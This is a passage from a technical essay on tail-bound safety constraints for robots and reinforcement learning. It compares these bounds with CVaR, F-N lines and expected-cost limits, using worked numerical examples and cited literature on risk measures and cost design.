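A mixture arises when a random choice before each episode decides which of two distributions the cost comes from. If they have exceedance probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the first comes up with probability λ, then the mixture has

P(C > c) = λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂.

If p₁ and p₂ are both at most α, this weighted average is too. The allowed set is therefore convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. For example, a delivery company might run two car designs that each meet the bound on the company's trips. If it assigns trips to them at random, in any proportion, the fleet will also meet the bound.

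The car that failed in every foggy episode met the overall bound only while fog was rare. By the same calculation, a car that meets the bound separately in fog, rain and clear weather will still meet it if their proportions change, because its overall cost distribution is always a mixture of those three. This doesn't hold for untested conditions or for changes within a tested one, such as thicker fog.

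The choice between designs has to be random, however. Suppose 4% of episodes are foggy and a different 4% are icy. Design 1 fails in exactly the foggy episodes and design 2 in exactly the icy ones, so both meet a bound of 0.05. A dispatcher who sends out design 1 in fog and design 2 the rest of the time gets a failure rate of 8%, while the opposite rule gives 0%. Neither fleet is a mixture in the sense above, because the choice of design depends on the episode.

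A mixture of policies can also meet the bound when one of the policies doesn't. Suppose policy A never exceeds a cost of 25, and policy B exceeds it in 10% of trips. If half the trips use A and half use B, the fleet exceeds 25 in 5% of trips, which is the most the bound allows. Passengers in the cars running B still face a 10% chance of failure. To protect them, a regulator has to apply the bound to each policy rather than to the fleet.

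The quantile also behaves consistently under mixing. If two distributions have the same 0.95-quantile q, so does any mixture of them, because both distribution functions are under 0.95 below q and at least 0.95 at q, and the same is then true of the mixture. Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, study risk measures with this property, which they call convex level sets: a mixture of two equally risky positions is exactly as risky as each of them. Decision theorists call it betweenness.

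### CVaR limits and mixtures

CVaR doesn't have convex level sets. If α = 0.1 and CVaR must be at most 10, a policy that costs 10 in every episode just passes, because its CVaR is 10. A policy that costs 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise also just passes, because its worst tenth consists of 1% of all episodes at 100 and 9% at 0, which average 10.

An even mixture of the two costs 100 in 0.5% of episodes, 10 in 50% and 0 in the remaining 49.5%. Its worst tenth now consists of 0.5% at 100 and 9.5% at 10, so

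CVaR = (0.005 × 100 + 0.095 × 10) / 0.1 = 14.5.

The mixture fails, although both policies in it passed. When the second policy was used alone, the worst tenth of episodes included its expensive episodes and some that cost nothing. In the mixture, the worst tenth includes those expensive episodes and others that cost 10.

Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves that the CVaR of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of its ingredients' CVaRs. A short proof uses the formula for CVaR as the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α. For any fixed η, the value of this expression for the mixture is the weighted average of its values for the ingredients. The mixture's CVaR minimizes that average using a single η, while the ingredients' CVaRs allow a different η for each ingredient, so the mixture's CVaR can't be lower than their weighted average.

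This means a fleet can fail a CVaR test even though every car in it passes, which can't happen with a tail bound. It's debatable whether this is a defect, because pooling the two designs didn't make anyone's trips more dangerous, and the company can avoid the problem by applying the CVaR limit to each design separately.

An engineer comparing two models that predict the 0.95-quantile of a policy's cost can penalize each model by 0.95 for every unit by which the actual cost exceeds its forecast and by 0.05 for every unit by which the cost falls short. Over many episodes, the true quantile gets the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule singles it out in this way. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) gives a short proof that every elicitable quantity has convex level sets. The average penalty under a mixture of distributions is a weighted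 average of the penalties under its components, so a forecast that is best for both components is also best for the mixture.

A scoring rule for CVaR would therefore have to make 10 the best forecast for the even mixture above, whose CVaR is 14.5, so no such rule exists. Ziegel credits this result to Gneiting. It is still possible to estimate CVaR, but not to rank CVaR forecasts by a simple average score.

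A tail bound with α = 0.05 requires the median cost of the worst 10% of episodes to be at most c, because that median is the 0.95-quantile of cost. Kou and Peng favour the median of the worst episodes over their mean for bank capital rules.

### Adding two costs

Tail bounds do badly when costs add up within an episode. Suppose a robot makes two deliveries per shift, and each one independently has a 4% chance of breaking goods worth 100. Each delivery's cost exceeds 25 with probability 0.04, so each meets a bound of 0.05. The probability that at least one delivery goes wrong is

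1 − 0.96² = 0.0784,

so the shift as a whole breaks the bound. Doubling the threshold to 50 for the two deliveries together doesn't help, since a single breakage costs 100.

Each delivery has a 0.95-quantile of 0, but their sum has a 0.95-quantile of 100. Ziegel notes that value at risk is often criticized in finance because it can rate two positions together as riskier than the sum of their separate risks. CVaR never exceeds that sum. With α = 0.05, each delivery has a CVaR of 80, so the separate values add up to 160, while the whole shift has a CVaR of 103.2.

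Limits on CVaR therefore carry over to sums but not to mixtures, while tail bounds carry over to mixtures but not to sums. The two operations are easy to confuse because both can be described as "combining" two systems. Dividing trips between two designs gives a mixture of their cost distributions, whereas two components that both incur costs on the same trip give a sum.

A tail bound still gives some guarantee about sums. If C₁ + C₂ exceeds c₁ + c₂, at least one of the two costs must exceed its own threshold. Therefore

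P(C₁ + C₂ > c₁ + c₂) ≤ P(C₁ > c₁) + P(C₂ > c₂),

whether or not the costs are independent. For the two deliveries this gives 0.08, which is exact if they never go wrong on the same shift. To guarantee 0.05 for the shift without knowing how the failures are related, the designer could hold each delivery to 0.025.

### Stricter conditions that guarantee the bound

Designers often impose a condition that is easier to compute or check than the tail bound. The condition guarantees the bound if every cost distribution it allows also satisfies the bound. The more distributions it excludes that satisfy the bound, the more acceptable designs it rejects.

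For costs that can't be negative, Markov's inequality gives one such condition, a mean of at most αc, or 1.25 in the running example. Any larger budget on the mean would admit policies that break the tail bound. For example, a budget of 1.3 would admit a policy that costs 25.1 in 5.1% of episodes and zero in the rest, which has a mean of 1.28.

A CVaR of at most c also suffices, because the CVaR is never below the quantile. For non-negative costs, this condition allows every distribution that meets the Markov condition of a mean of at most αc. The worst α fraction of episodes can't contribute more than the entire mean, so the CVaR is at most E[C] / α, which is then at most c.

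Another option is available to a designer who knows only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. Cantelli's inequality says that for any t > 0,

P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

It follows from Markov's inequality applied to a square. Whenever C ≥ μ + t, the quantity (C − μ + s)² is at least (t + s)² for any s ≥ 0. Its mean is σ² + s², so the probability is at most (σ² + s²) / (t + s)². The choice s = σ²/t makes this as small as possible and gives the formula. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t shows that the tail bound holds whenever

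c ≥ μ + σ√((1 − α)/α).

With α = 0.05, the threshold has to be at least 4.36 standard deviations above the mean. If the designer knew the cost was normally distributed, 1.645 would be enough. The gap widens quickly as α shrinks. At α = 0.001, the threshold has to be at least 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.09 for a cost known to be normal.

The larger multiple is sufficient for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and for some distributions it is necessary. For example, a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 21.8. Cantelli's condition then gives a threshold of 5 + 4.36 × 21.8, which before rounding equals 100, the cost of a bad episode.

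Cantelli's condition is also stricter than the CVaR limit. CVaR is a weighted average of cost in which the worst α fraction of episodes have weight 1/α and the rest have weight 0. These weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √((1 − α)/α). CVaR exceeds μ by the covariance between weight and cost, which can't be larger than the product of their standard deviations, so CVaR is at most μ + σ√((1 − α)/α).

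The table compares the conditions for c = 25 and α = 0.05. Each column heading gives the limit.

| Cost of an episode | P(C > 25), at most 0.05 | CVaR, at most 25 | μ + 4.36σ, at most 25 | Mean, at most 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 20 (policy A) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Uniform between 0 and 20 | 0 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 in 0.1%, otherwise 0 | 0.001 | 20 | 138.8 | 1 |
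| 100 in 4%, otherwise 0 | 0.04 | 80 | 89.4 | 4 |
| 100 in 10%, otherwise 0 (policy B) | 0.1 | 100 | 140.8 | 10 |

The policy that costs 100 in 4% of episodes meets the tail bound but none of the three conditions, so none of them is necessary. Policy A meets Cantelli's condition but not Markov's, while the policy with a rare cost of 1,000 meets Markov's but not Cantelli's. The uniform cost fails Cantelli's condition even though it never exceeds 20, because the mean and standard deviation alone can't establish that maximum.

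The set of distributions that satisfy Cantelli's condition isn't closed under mixtures either. Constant costs of 0 and 25 both satisfy the condition, but their even mixture has mean and standard deviation both equal to 12.5, so it would need a threshold of about 67, even though its cost never exceeds 25.

### From distributions to design settings

Engineers choose settings, such as a braking force or the weights of a neural network, which determine the cost distribution. Averaging two settings is not the same as mixing their distributions, and the average of two settings that meet the bound can violate it.

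Suppose a car can brake at settings from 0 to 10. In 4% of episodes, another vehicle follows so closely that any setting above 2 causes a rear-end collision. In another 4%, somebody steps into the road and any setting below 8 is too gentle. In the remaining 92%, every setting works. Setting 1 fails only when somebody steps out, and setting 9 fails only when a vehicle is too close behind, so each fails in 4% of episodes and meets a bound of 0.05. Setting 5 fails in both situations, for a total of 8%, which exceeds the bound.

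The acceptable settings therefore form two separate ranges, 0 to 2 and 8 to 10, even though the set of allowed distributions is convex. Within any one episode, the cost function gives a single unbroken range of safe settings. The gap appears because the two ends of the scale fail in different episodes, and the middle fails in all of those episodes. Since each episode's safe range is unbroken, the middle is safe whenever both ends are, so it fails in at most 2α of episodes.

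A car that picked 1 or 9 at random before each episode would have a true mixture of the two distributions, and it would fail in 4% of episodes. The car has to keep its choice for the whole episode. If one driving policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, choosing between them again at every step may send the car straight into the obstacle.

This makes it harder to search for a good design. A search that starts at 1, moves in small steps and never leaves the acceptable settings can't reach 9, even if the car would perform much better there. A budget on the average cost can also produce separate ranges, because the expected cost may not be convex in the settings. But it is convex if the cost in every episode is, as could be the case here if the cost measured how far the setting lies outside the safe range. The settings within the average budget then form a single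 range, while the tail bound can still allow two separate ones.

### A requirement on the system and not on its runs

Deglurkar and colleagues describe their tail bound on a driving system as a set of allowable cost distributions, and add in a footnote that such a set is technically a hyperproperty rather than a property. In formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check systems, a property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all of its possible runs belong to the set. "Never come within two metres of a cyclist" is a property because someone can check each run on its own.

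A tail bound with α strictly between 0 and 1 can't take this form. For example, with c = 25 and α = 0.05, the policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 4% of episodes meets the bound and Policy B doesn't, even though the two policies can have exactly the same possible runs.

A hyperproperty is a set of properties, and it can express requirements that involve many runs at once. *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduces a logic for stating such requirements and gives mean response time and percentage uptime as examples from service contracts. A tail bound is a probabilistic hyperproperty because it depends on how often each run occurs, not only on which runs are possible.

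Much of the work on hyperproperties comes from computer security, where absolute rules have run into a familiar difficulty. The classic rule of noninterference says that if two runs have the same public inputs, they must have the same public outputs, whatever the secret data. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, point out that even a password checker breaks this rule, since its reply reveals whether a guess was right. They propose a logic in which a designer can instead limit the probability that an attacker's best single guess is correct. In their notation, a tail bound is one of the simplest possible formulas,

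𝔼π. 𝟙(C(π) > c) ≤ α,

where π is a run and 𝟙(C(π) > c) is the yes-or-no cost h(C) from earlier. Their logic also allows a maximum in front of the average, so it can state a bound that must hold in the worst kind of weather and not just overall.

The distinction matters because Deglurkar and colleagues want to derive a requirement for one component from the bound on the whole system, and the usual theory of contracts between components deals with properties. They point to an extension that covers hyperproperties, which *Hypercontracts* (2021) develops.

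A system that meets a tail bound can also start violating it by running less often. This can't happen with a property that every run must satisfy, because the runs that remain after some are cancelled still satisfy it. Suppose a car makes 100 trips a day and on average exceeds the cost threshold on 4 of them, which meets a bound of 5%. If the operator cancels 48 of the 96 safe trips, the car exceeds the threshold on 4 of 52 trips, or 7.7%, and violates the bound.

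## What does the bound leave uncontrolled above the threshold?

With c = 25 and α = 0.05, a policy that has zero cost in 96% of episodes meets the tail bound whether its cost in the remaining 4% is 26 or 1,000,000. Its average cost is 1.04 in the first case and 40,000 in the second.

The freedom the bound leaves above the threshold matters more because a designer or learning algorithm usually looks for the policy with the highest return among those that meet the bound. If preventing the worst failures takes more effort than preventing mild ones, this search will favour policies that prevent the mild ones and let the worst happen.

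### Saving on the worst outcomes

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor would trade continuously to maximise the expected utility of wealth at a fixed date, if the probability of ending below a set floor could be at most α. If lost wealth is the cost, this constraint is a tail bound.

The investor has to pay for insurance in advance to guarantee the floor in any given future state of the market, and insurance is most expensive for the states in which markets do worst. The constraint lets the investor leave states with a total probability of α uninsured, so the cheapest way to comply is to leave the worst states uninsured. The investor then ends with exactly the floor in a range of moderately bad states and has no protection in the worst ones. Because insuring the moderately bad states uses up money, the investor also has less wealth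 in the worst states than someone with no constraint.

One of their examples has an investor with logarithmic utility, a starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, a horizon of one year and α = 0.01. Their formulas give these results:

| | No constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ending below 0.9 | 28% | 1% |
| Average wealth in the worst 1% of outcomes | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Expected shortfall below 0.9, over all outcomes | 0.051 | 0.0055 |

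The constraint removes about nine-tenths of the expected shortfall, but it increases losses in the worst states, by 1% to 10% across all the settings that Basak and Shapiro compared.

They also report losses two to ten times larger under the tail bound than under a different limit, which they recommend instead. That limit caps the expected shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices. An investor under this cap partly insures the worst states and ends up with more wealth there than an unconstrained investor. How much larger the losses are under the tail bound depends on how tight the cap is. For a logarithmic investor over three months, losses in the worst states were 1.3 to 2 times as large under the tail bound when the cap roughly matched the loss that the tail bound left uninsured.

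The result also depends on how prices move. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden price jumps and finds that they push the investor towards insuring every state, which reduces the problem.

### Near the threshold and beyond it

Basak and Shapiro's investor can adjust the portfolio during the year. When wealth might not reach the floor, the investor holds more shares than an unconstrained investor would, because a rise in the market could still lift wealth to the floor. If the market keeps falling until the floor is out of reach, the investor returns to the unconstrained strategy. An investor under the cap on expected shortfall never holds more shares than an unconstrained one.

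A robot under a tail bound can face the same incentives. Suppose a warehouse robot's cost is the value of the goods it breaks during a shift, the threshold is 25, and a stack worth 30 is about to fall. If the robot lets it fall, the cost is 30. If it lunges for the stack, half the time it saves some of the goods and the cost is 20, and half the time it pulls down the whole shelf and the cost is 1,000. Lunging raises the expected cost from 30 to 510, but it halves the probability of exceeding the threshold.

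Now suppose the robot has already broken goods worth 30. Broken goods stay broken, so nothing it does in the rest of the shift can change whether the cost exceeds 25. In symbols, a designer can often turn the constrained problem into maximising

E[R] − λ · P(C > c),

where R is the return and λ is a penalty for exceeding the threshold. Once the accumulated cost is above c, the second term is the same for every possible continuation, so the best continuation is the one with the highest return, however much more it breaks.

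The investor still has a reason to limit losses above the threshold, because utility falls faster with each further loss as wealth approaches zero. A robot whose return only counts the parcels it moves has no reason besides the bound to limit cost. However, its policy can exploit this only if it has information about how much cost has accumulated. Lu and Yi's method provides this information because a policy needs it to make full use of a tail bound. One method that Tetteh and Fleming tested removes the incentive by replacing the reward with a penalty once the budget has run out.

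### Limiting severity as well

The most common fix is to limit CVaR, the average cost of the worst α fraction of episodes. With α = 0.05, the policy that costs 26 in 4% of episodes has a CVaR of 20.8, and the one that costs 1,000,000 has a CVaR of 800,000. If CVaR is limited to 25, a policy that fails in 4% of episodes and otherwise costs nothing can cost at most 31.25 when it fails. Majumdar and Pavone recount that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace value at risk with CVaR for market risk.

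The designer then has to assign costs to outcomes above the threshold again, and to estimate an average that depends on the rarest episodes. Majumdar and Pavone point out another problem for robots that make decisions in sequence. A plan can meet a CVaR limit in every situation the robot might face after its first step, yet violate the limit before that step. The even mixture with a CVaR of 14.5 is an example, if the first step reveals which of its two distributions the cost will come from. With a limit of 10, the robot would reject the plan at the start, even though the plan would meet the limit after the first step whichever distribution was revealed.

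This can't happen with a tail bound, because if several distributions meet the bound, any mixture of them does too. To restore consistency, Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. In the example, this gives a risk of 10 both at the start and after the first step. They concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret, since it is no longer the average of the worst episodes.

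A hard limit on the worst case would control severity more directly. If the cost can never exceed 1,000 and the tail bound holds, the expected cost is at most 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 73.75. But as Majumdar and Pavone put it, a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". A hard limit is more practical when it applies to something the machine controls. For example, a speed limiter can cap the car's speed, but not the number of people who might be in its way.

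### Limits at several thresholds

Designers can also keep the tail bound and add more of them, with a smaller permitted probability at each higher threshold. Safety regulators have long done this for accidents that kill people. They plot F(n), the frequency per year of accidents with n or more deaths, and compare the curve with a limit called an F-N line:

F(n) ≤ L / nˢ for every n.

L is the highest permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and s determines how quickly the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with slope −s. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives examples of such limits for industrial hazards in the Netherlands, dams in North America and chemical risks in Hong Kong and Britain. The Dutch limit for industrial sites has L = 10⁻³ per year and s = 2, so accidents with ten or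 more deaths are allowed at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents with a hundred or more at most once in ten million years.

Engineers call a line with s = 1 risk neutral, because ten times as many deaths require a frequency ten times lower. The name is misleading if it suggests a limit on the expected number of deaths. The expected number per year is F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …, since an accident that kills n people counts once in each of the first n terms. With s = 1, the line therefore allows up to

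L · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …),

which is infinite. Regulators can avoid this by adding a largest permitted accident. If that is 1,000 deaths, the sum comes to about 7.5L. With s = 2 the sum is finite without any cut-off, and the Dutch line limits a site to about 0.0016 expected deaths per year.

The sum also illustrates one of two objections in Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* Whether a site passes depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. As Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, explain, the test amounts to calculating

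v = max over n of F(n) · nˢ / L

and accepting the site if v is at most 1. Take s = 1 and a cut-off at 1,000 deaths. A site whose curve follows the line all the way has v = 1 and passes, with about 7.5L expected deaths per year. A site with only one possible accident, at a frequency 1% above the line, has v = 1.01 and fails, with 1.01L expected deaths per year.

Evans and Verlander consider their other objection more serious. They argue that such limits are inconsistent, in that the verdict on two systems together can disagree with the verdicts on each one. If two systems are each just tolerable, they say, then the pair should be just tolerable when measured against the sum of the two limits. Evans and Høj give a counterexample with the line 1/n. One system has an accident with 10 deaths every ten years on average, and the other has an accident with 100 deaths every hundred years. Each has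 v = 1. The combined limit is 2/n, and the combined frequency of accidents with at least 10 deaths is 0.11, so

v = 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55.

At 100 deaths the ratio is 0.5, so the pair ends up well inside the limit.

### Two rejected systems with an acceptable mixture

Because of that slack, two failures can become a pass. Suppose a specification allows the cost to exceed 10 with probability at most 0.1 and to exceed 100 with probability at most 0.01.

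| | P(C > 10), at most 0.1 | P(C > 100), at most 0.01 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.15 | 0 | fails |
| System Y | 0.015 | 0.015 | fails |
| Even mixture | 0.0825 | 0.0075 | passes |

X breaks only the first limit and Y breaks only the second. Mixing the two systems averages their probabilities of high cost, which brings the mixture within both limits. An operator with two rejected designs could therefore run a fleet that passes by tossing a coin before each trip to choose between them, even though every passenger would ride in a car whose design had failed.

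With a single threshold, mixing two systems that both violate the bound cannot produce one that satisfies it. If both exceedance probabilities are above α, so is every weighted average of them. One tail bound is therefore more consistent than several, because an exceedance probability is itself an expected cost. Any limit on the average of some function of cost has the same consistency, since mixing two systems averages their scores.

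Evans and Verlander's remedy is to use such an average, choosing the system with the lowest expected disutility, where disutility is a number for how bad an accident is. Suppose X's cost is 20 whenever it exceeds 10, Y's cost is 200 whenever it exceeds 100, and both costs are otherwise zero. If disutility equals cost, then X, Y and their mixture all have an expected disutility of 3, so any limit on it will either allow all three or rule out all three.

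A designer who wants to keep the two thresholds can add the two exceedance probabilities together, each divided by its limit:

P(C > 10) / 0.1 + P(C > 100) / 0.01 ≤ 1.

This is a limit on expected disutility, where disutility is 0 for costs up to 10, 10 for costs above 10 and up to 100, and 110 for costs above 100. X scores 1.5, Y scores 1.65 and their mixture scores 1.575, so all three fail. But the combined condition is stricter than the two separate limits. A system with a 0.08 probability of exceeding a cost of 10 and a 0.008 probability of exceeding 100 meets both limits, but it scores 1.6 and fails the combined condition. The designer also has to defend treating a cost of 150 as eleven times as bad as a cost of 50.

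Whether the coin toss exposes a real defect depends on what the limits are for. If a regulator only cares how often accidents of each size happen across a whole fleet, it exposes no defect, because the mixed fleet has fewer accidents above 10 than a fleet of X and fewer above 100 than a fleet of Y. If the limits are meant to protect each passenger, they should apply to each design, and mixing designs would not help the operator meet them.

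### When information lowers the return

Free information normally can't hurt a decision maker, who can always ignore it. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gave an example with a chance constraint in which information had negative value, and perfect information was worse than a sample.

In an invented example, a delivery car chooses each day between a mountain road, with a return of 10, and a valley road, with a return of 4. On 4% of days there is a rockfall on the mountain road, and driving into it incurs a cost above the threshold. With α = 0.05, the car can take the mountain road every day and still satisfy the bound, for an average return of 10.

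Now the operator installs a sensor that reports every rockfall, and the bound has to hold each day given the information the car has. After a report, the mountain road is certain to fail, so the car has to take the valley road. Its average return falls to 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 4 = 9.76. A cheaper sensor that detects half of the rockfalls and gives no false alarms would lower it to 9.88. So the perfect sensor is worth less (−0.24) than the cheaper one (−0.12), as in Blau's example.

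By preventing failures, the cheap sensor lowers the exceedance probability from 4% to 2%, and the perfect one lowers it to zero. But 4% already met the bound, so the specification gives no reason to add either sensor, and an operator who maximises return would leave them out.

The operator could instead apply the bound to all days together. The car may then ignore the report, so the information can no longer have negative value. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a related result for agents who guard against the worst of several probability distributions. Information can harm these agents if they have to act on it, but not if they are free to ignore it. But ignoring the report here means driving into a reported rockfall, and a tail bound over all days permits this on up to 5% of them.

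Subtracting a penalty for failure from the return avoids both problems. If driving into a rockfall lowers that day's return from 10 to 10 − k, the car should take the valley road after a report whenever k is above 6. The perfect sensor is then worth 0.04k − 0.24, which is positive, until k reaches 150. Above that, its value stays at 5.76, because without the sensor the car would always take the valley road. If k is 6 or less, the car should ignore the report and the sensor is worth nothing. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) favoured a method of this kind, stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner assigns a cost to the corrective action that follows a bad outcome. They compared it with chance-constrained programming, which they called "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

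Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, complained that Blau had only sketched the philosophical objections he drew from his example. The argument was still going twelve years later, when Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used a numerical example to show that the value of information is hard to explain within a chance-constrained problem.

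### Axioms for measuring a robot's risk

Majumdar and Pavone approach the choice of a risk measure from the other end, by asking what any sensible one should satisfy. They define a robot's risk as the deposit that their imagined agency demands to cover its costs, and propose six axioms:

- If one robot costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the risk by that amount.
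- Multiplying all costs by the same factor multiplies the risk by that factor.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).
- If two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of both is exactly the sum.
- Two robots with the same cost distribution have the same risk.

The expected cost, CVaR and the worst-case cost satisfy all six axioms. The quantile, which a tail bound limits, satisfies all but subadditivity, which it violated for the robot with two deliveries per shift.

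Subadditivity, together with the other five axioms, makes a risk measure depend on how large the highest costs are. Any measure that satisfies all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, from the expected cost (the average of all episodes) to the worst case. Each CVaR gives the highest-cost outcomes at least as much weight as their probability, so any weighted average of them does too.

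Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the difference between a quantile and CVaR with two robots. The first incurs a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second incurs a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10¹⁰, with the same probabilities. The 0.7-quantiles are 2 and 1.99, so a designer who minimises that quantile picks the second robot, while one who minimises CVaR at the same level picks the first.

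Some measures that do respond to severity fail more basic axioms. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same circumstances. The second is never better, but its costs vary less, so the sum of its mean and variance is lower, at 3.44 against 3.75. A formula that Dutch flood experts have proposed for national risk limits, the mean number of deaths plus three standard deviations, has the same flaw. If the numbers above were deaths, the result would fall from about 5.9 in the first case to 5.2 in the second, so making the mildest outcome deadlier would count as an improvement under this formula.

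The tail bound limits a quantile of the cost, and the quantile violates only one of the axioms, subadditivity, which is also the hardest to justify. Majumdar and Pavone justify it by diversification, since one robot may make up for another's failure. They doubt that this makes sense for low-level control, where a humanoid might have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target. The humanoid can't do one task without the other, so the sum of the two separate risks has no clear meaning. If designers drop subadditivity for low-level control, the quantile satisfies all the remaining axioms. The example with 10¹⁰ is still a good reason not to rely on the quantile alone, but designers would have to find it convincing without the support of an axiom.

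### In defence of the limits

Minimising expected disutility requires numbers that nobody has agreed on, such as how much worse, if at all, one accident with 1,000 deaths is than 1,000 accidents with one death each. British regulators have referred to "societal concerns" about large accidents, a concept that *Valuation of health and safety benefits* calls "elusive and nebulous". NERA's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a recurring problem in deciding when safety measures deserve much more spending than the expected reduction in human costs would justify.

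This defence works better for a single threshold, which doesn't need such numbers, than for an F-N line. Choosing s = 2 instead of s = 1 is already a judgment about how much worse large accidents are, though a less explicit one than a table of disutilities.

A limit also gives the public a standard to hold an authority to. According to TU Delft, Dutch authorities must justify any case in which an industrial site exceeds the F-N line, and they must also justify accepting the risk when a site stays below it. Because they don't judge a site by the line alone, an odd result does less damage. If two designs are each rejected but a mixture of them passes, an official can ask why.

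The other argument for the bound is that nobody has to use it alone. Dutch advisers proposed calculating three acceptable failure probabilities for flood defences and applying the strictest: one based on the risk to an individual, one on the number of people a flood might kill, and one on economic costs and benefits. The individual limit doesn't depend on how many people a flood would kill, but where a flood could kill many, the limit based on deaths is stricter.

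But combining separate limits can bring back the reversal, even if only one of them is a tail bound. Suppose the exceedance probability must be at most 0.05 and the expected cost at most 8. A policy that costs 26 in 8% of episodes and nothing otherwise fails the first limit, and one that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise fails the second. An even mixture of the two has an exceedance probability of 0.045 and an expected cost of 6.04, so it passes both.

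Minimising expected cost among the policies that meet the tail bound, much as Arzac's investor maximises expected wealth, avoids this problem, because two policies that each fail a single tail bound can't pass it when mixed. It also gives a robot that has already exceeded the threshold a reason to stop breaking things. But if every policy that meets the bound has a large expected cost, the designer will still get one of them unless the specification also limits expected cost.

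## How do designers choose the cost and its threshold?

A tail bound can only limit harm that the cost measures. Before α matters, a designer has to decide which harm to measure, how to turn a whole episode into one number, and how high that number can go before the episode counts as a failure.

### Which harm to measure

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), safety engineers usually identify the hazards first, then estimate how likely and how serious each one is, work out how to reduce it, and only then write the safety requirements. A designer who instead picks a cost because the simulator already records it may leave hazards out. For a warehouse robot, the hazards might include hitting a worker, dropping goods and blocking a fire exit, but a cost based on the value of broken goods would cover only the second.

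When the harm is too rare to count, designers often measure near misses. Suppose a car hits someone in one of every 100,000 trips and passes within half a metre of someone in one of every 500. A test of 10,000 trips would contain about 20 close passes and probably no collisions. But close passes are a good substitute only if designs with more of them injure more people. A car that often edges past pedestrians at walking pace may injure fewer than one that rarely comes close but does so at 50 km/h.

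The designer also chooses how cost grows with the hazard. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, defines cost in several ways. A robot incurs a fixed cost for each step in which it exceeds a speed limit or touches the ground with the wrong limb. The cost of entering a hazard can grow with how far the robot goes in, and the cost of height is zero up to a limit and increases above it.

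Some of these costs contain their own threshold, separate from c. In the running tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. A designer who applies c to the total therefore sets two thresholds, one for the speed at each step and one for the number of steps that may exceed it. Changing either can change whether an episode fails.

### From many steps to one number

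If xₜ is the cost at time step t, the designer can add up the costs, take the largest one, or record only whether any step broke a limit. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider a sum natural for quantities such as fuel or total exposure, but less suitable for limits on joint torque or footstep force. Staying well below such a limit at one time step doesn't make up for exceeding it at another.

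In an invented example, a robot arm works beside a person, and the cost at each step is how hard the arm presses on the person's hand, in newtons.

| Episode | Sum over steps | Worst step | Any step above 150 N? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N for 100 steps | 500 | 5 | no |
| 300 N for one step | 300 | 300 | yes |

The sum is higher for the light touch than for the blow, so any threshold on the sum that rules out the blow also rules out the light touch.

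Summing costs over steps has other side effects. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard, it can halve its total by crossing twice as fast, whether or not that is safer. One mistake can also add to the sum many times. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger again soon afterwards, which gives summed costs a heavy upper tail. Using only the highest single-step cost avoids this, but then ten equally hard collisions get the same cost as one.

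Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, classify each episode as a failure or not. In their running example, a controller has to keep a pendulum upright, and the episode fails if the pendulum leans π/4 (45°) or more from vertical at any step. An engineer could get the same results by recording the largest angle in each episode and comparing it with 45°. The engineer could then also count how many episodes would have failed at 30° or 60° without running them again.

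### Grounds for a threshold

Some thresholds rest on evidence about injury. The US standard for protecting car occupants in crashes, FMVSS 208, limits the Head Injury Criterion, a score that engineers calculate from the acceleration of a crash-test dummy's head:

HIC = max over t₁ < t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) · ā^2.5.

Here ā is the average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity. The interval can last at most 15 milliseconds. The limit is 700 for a dummy the size of an average man, and a constant acceleration of about 74 times gravity over the full 15 milliseconds reaches that limit. Because of the exponent, a short, violent blow scores higher than a longer, gentler one that changes the head's speed by the same amount.

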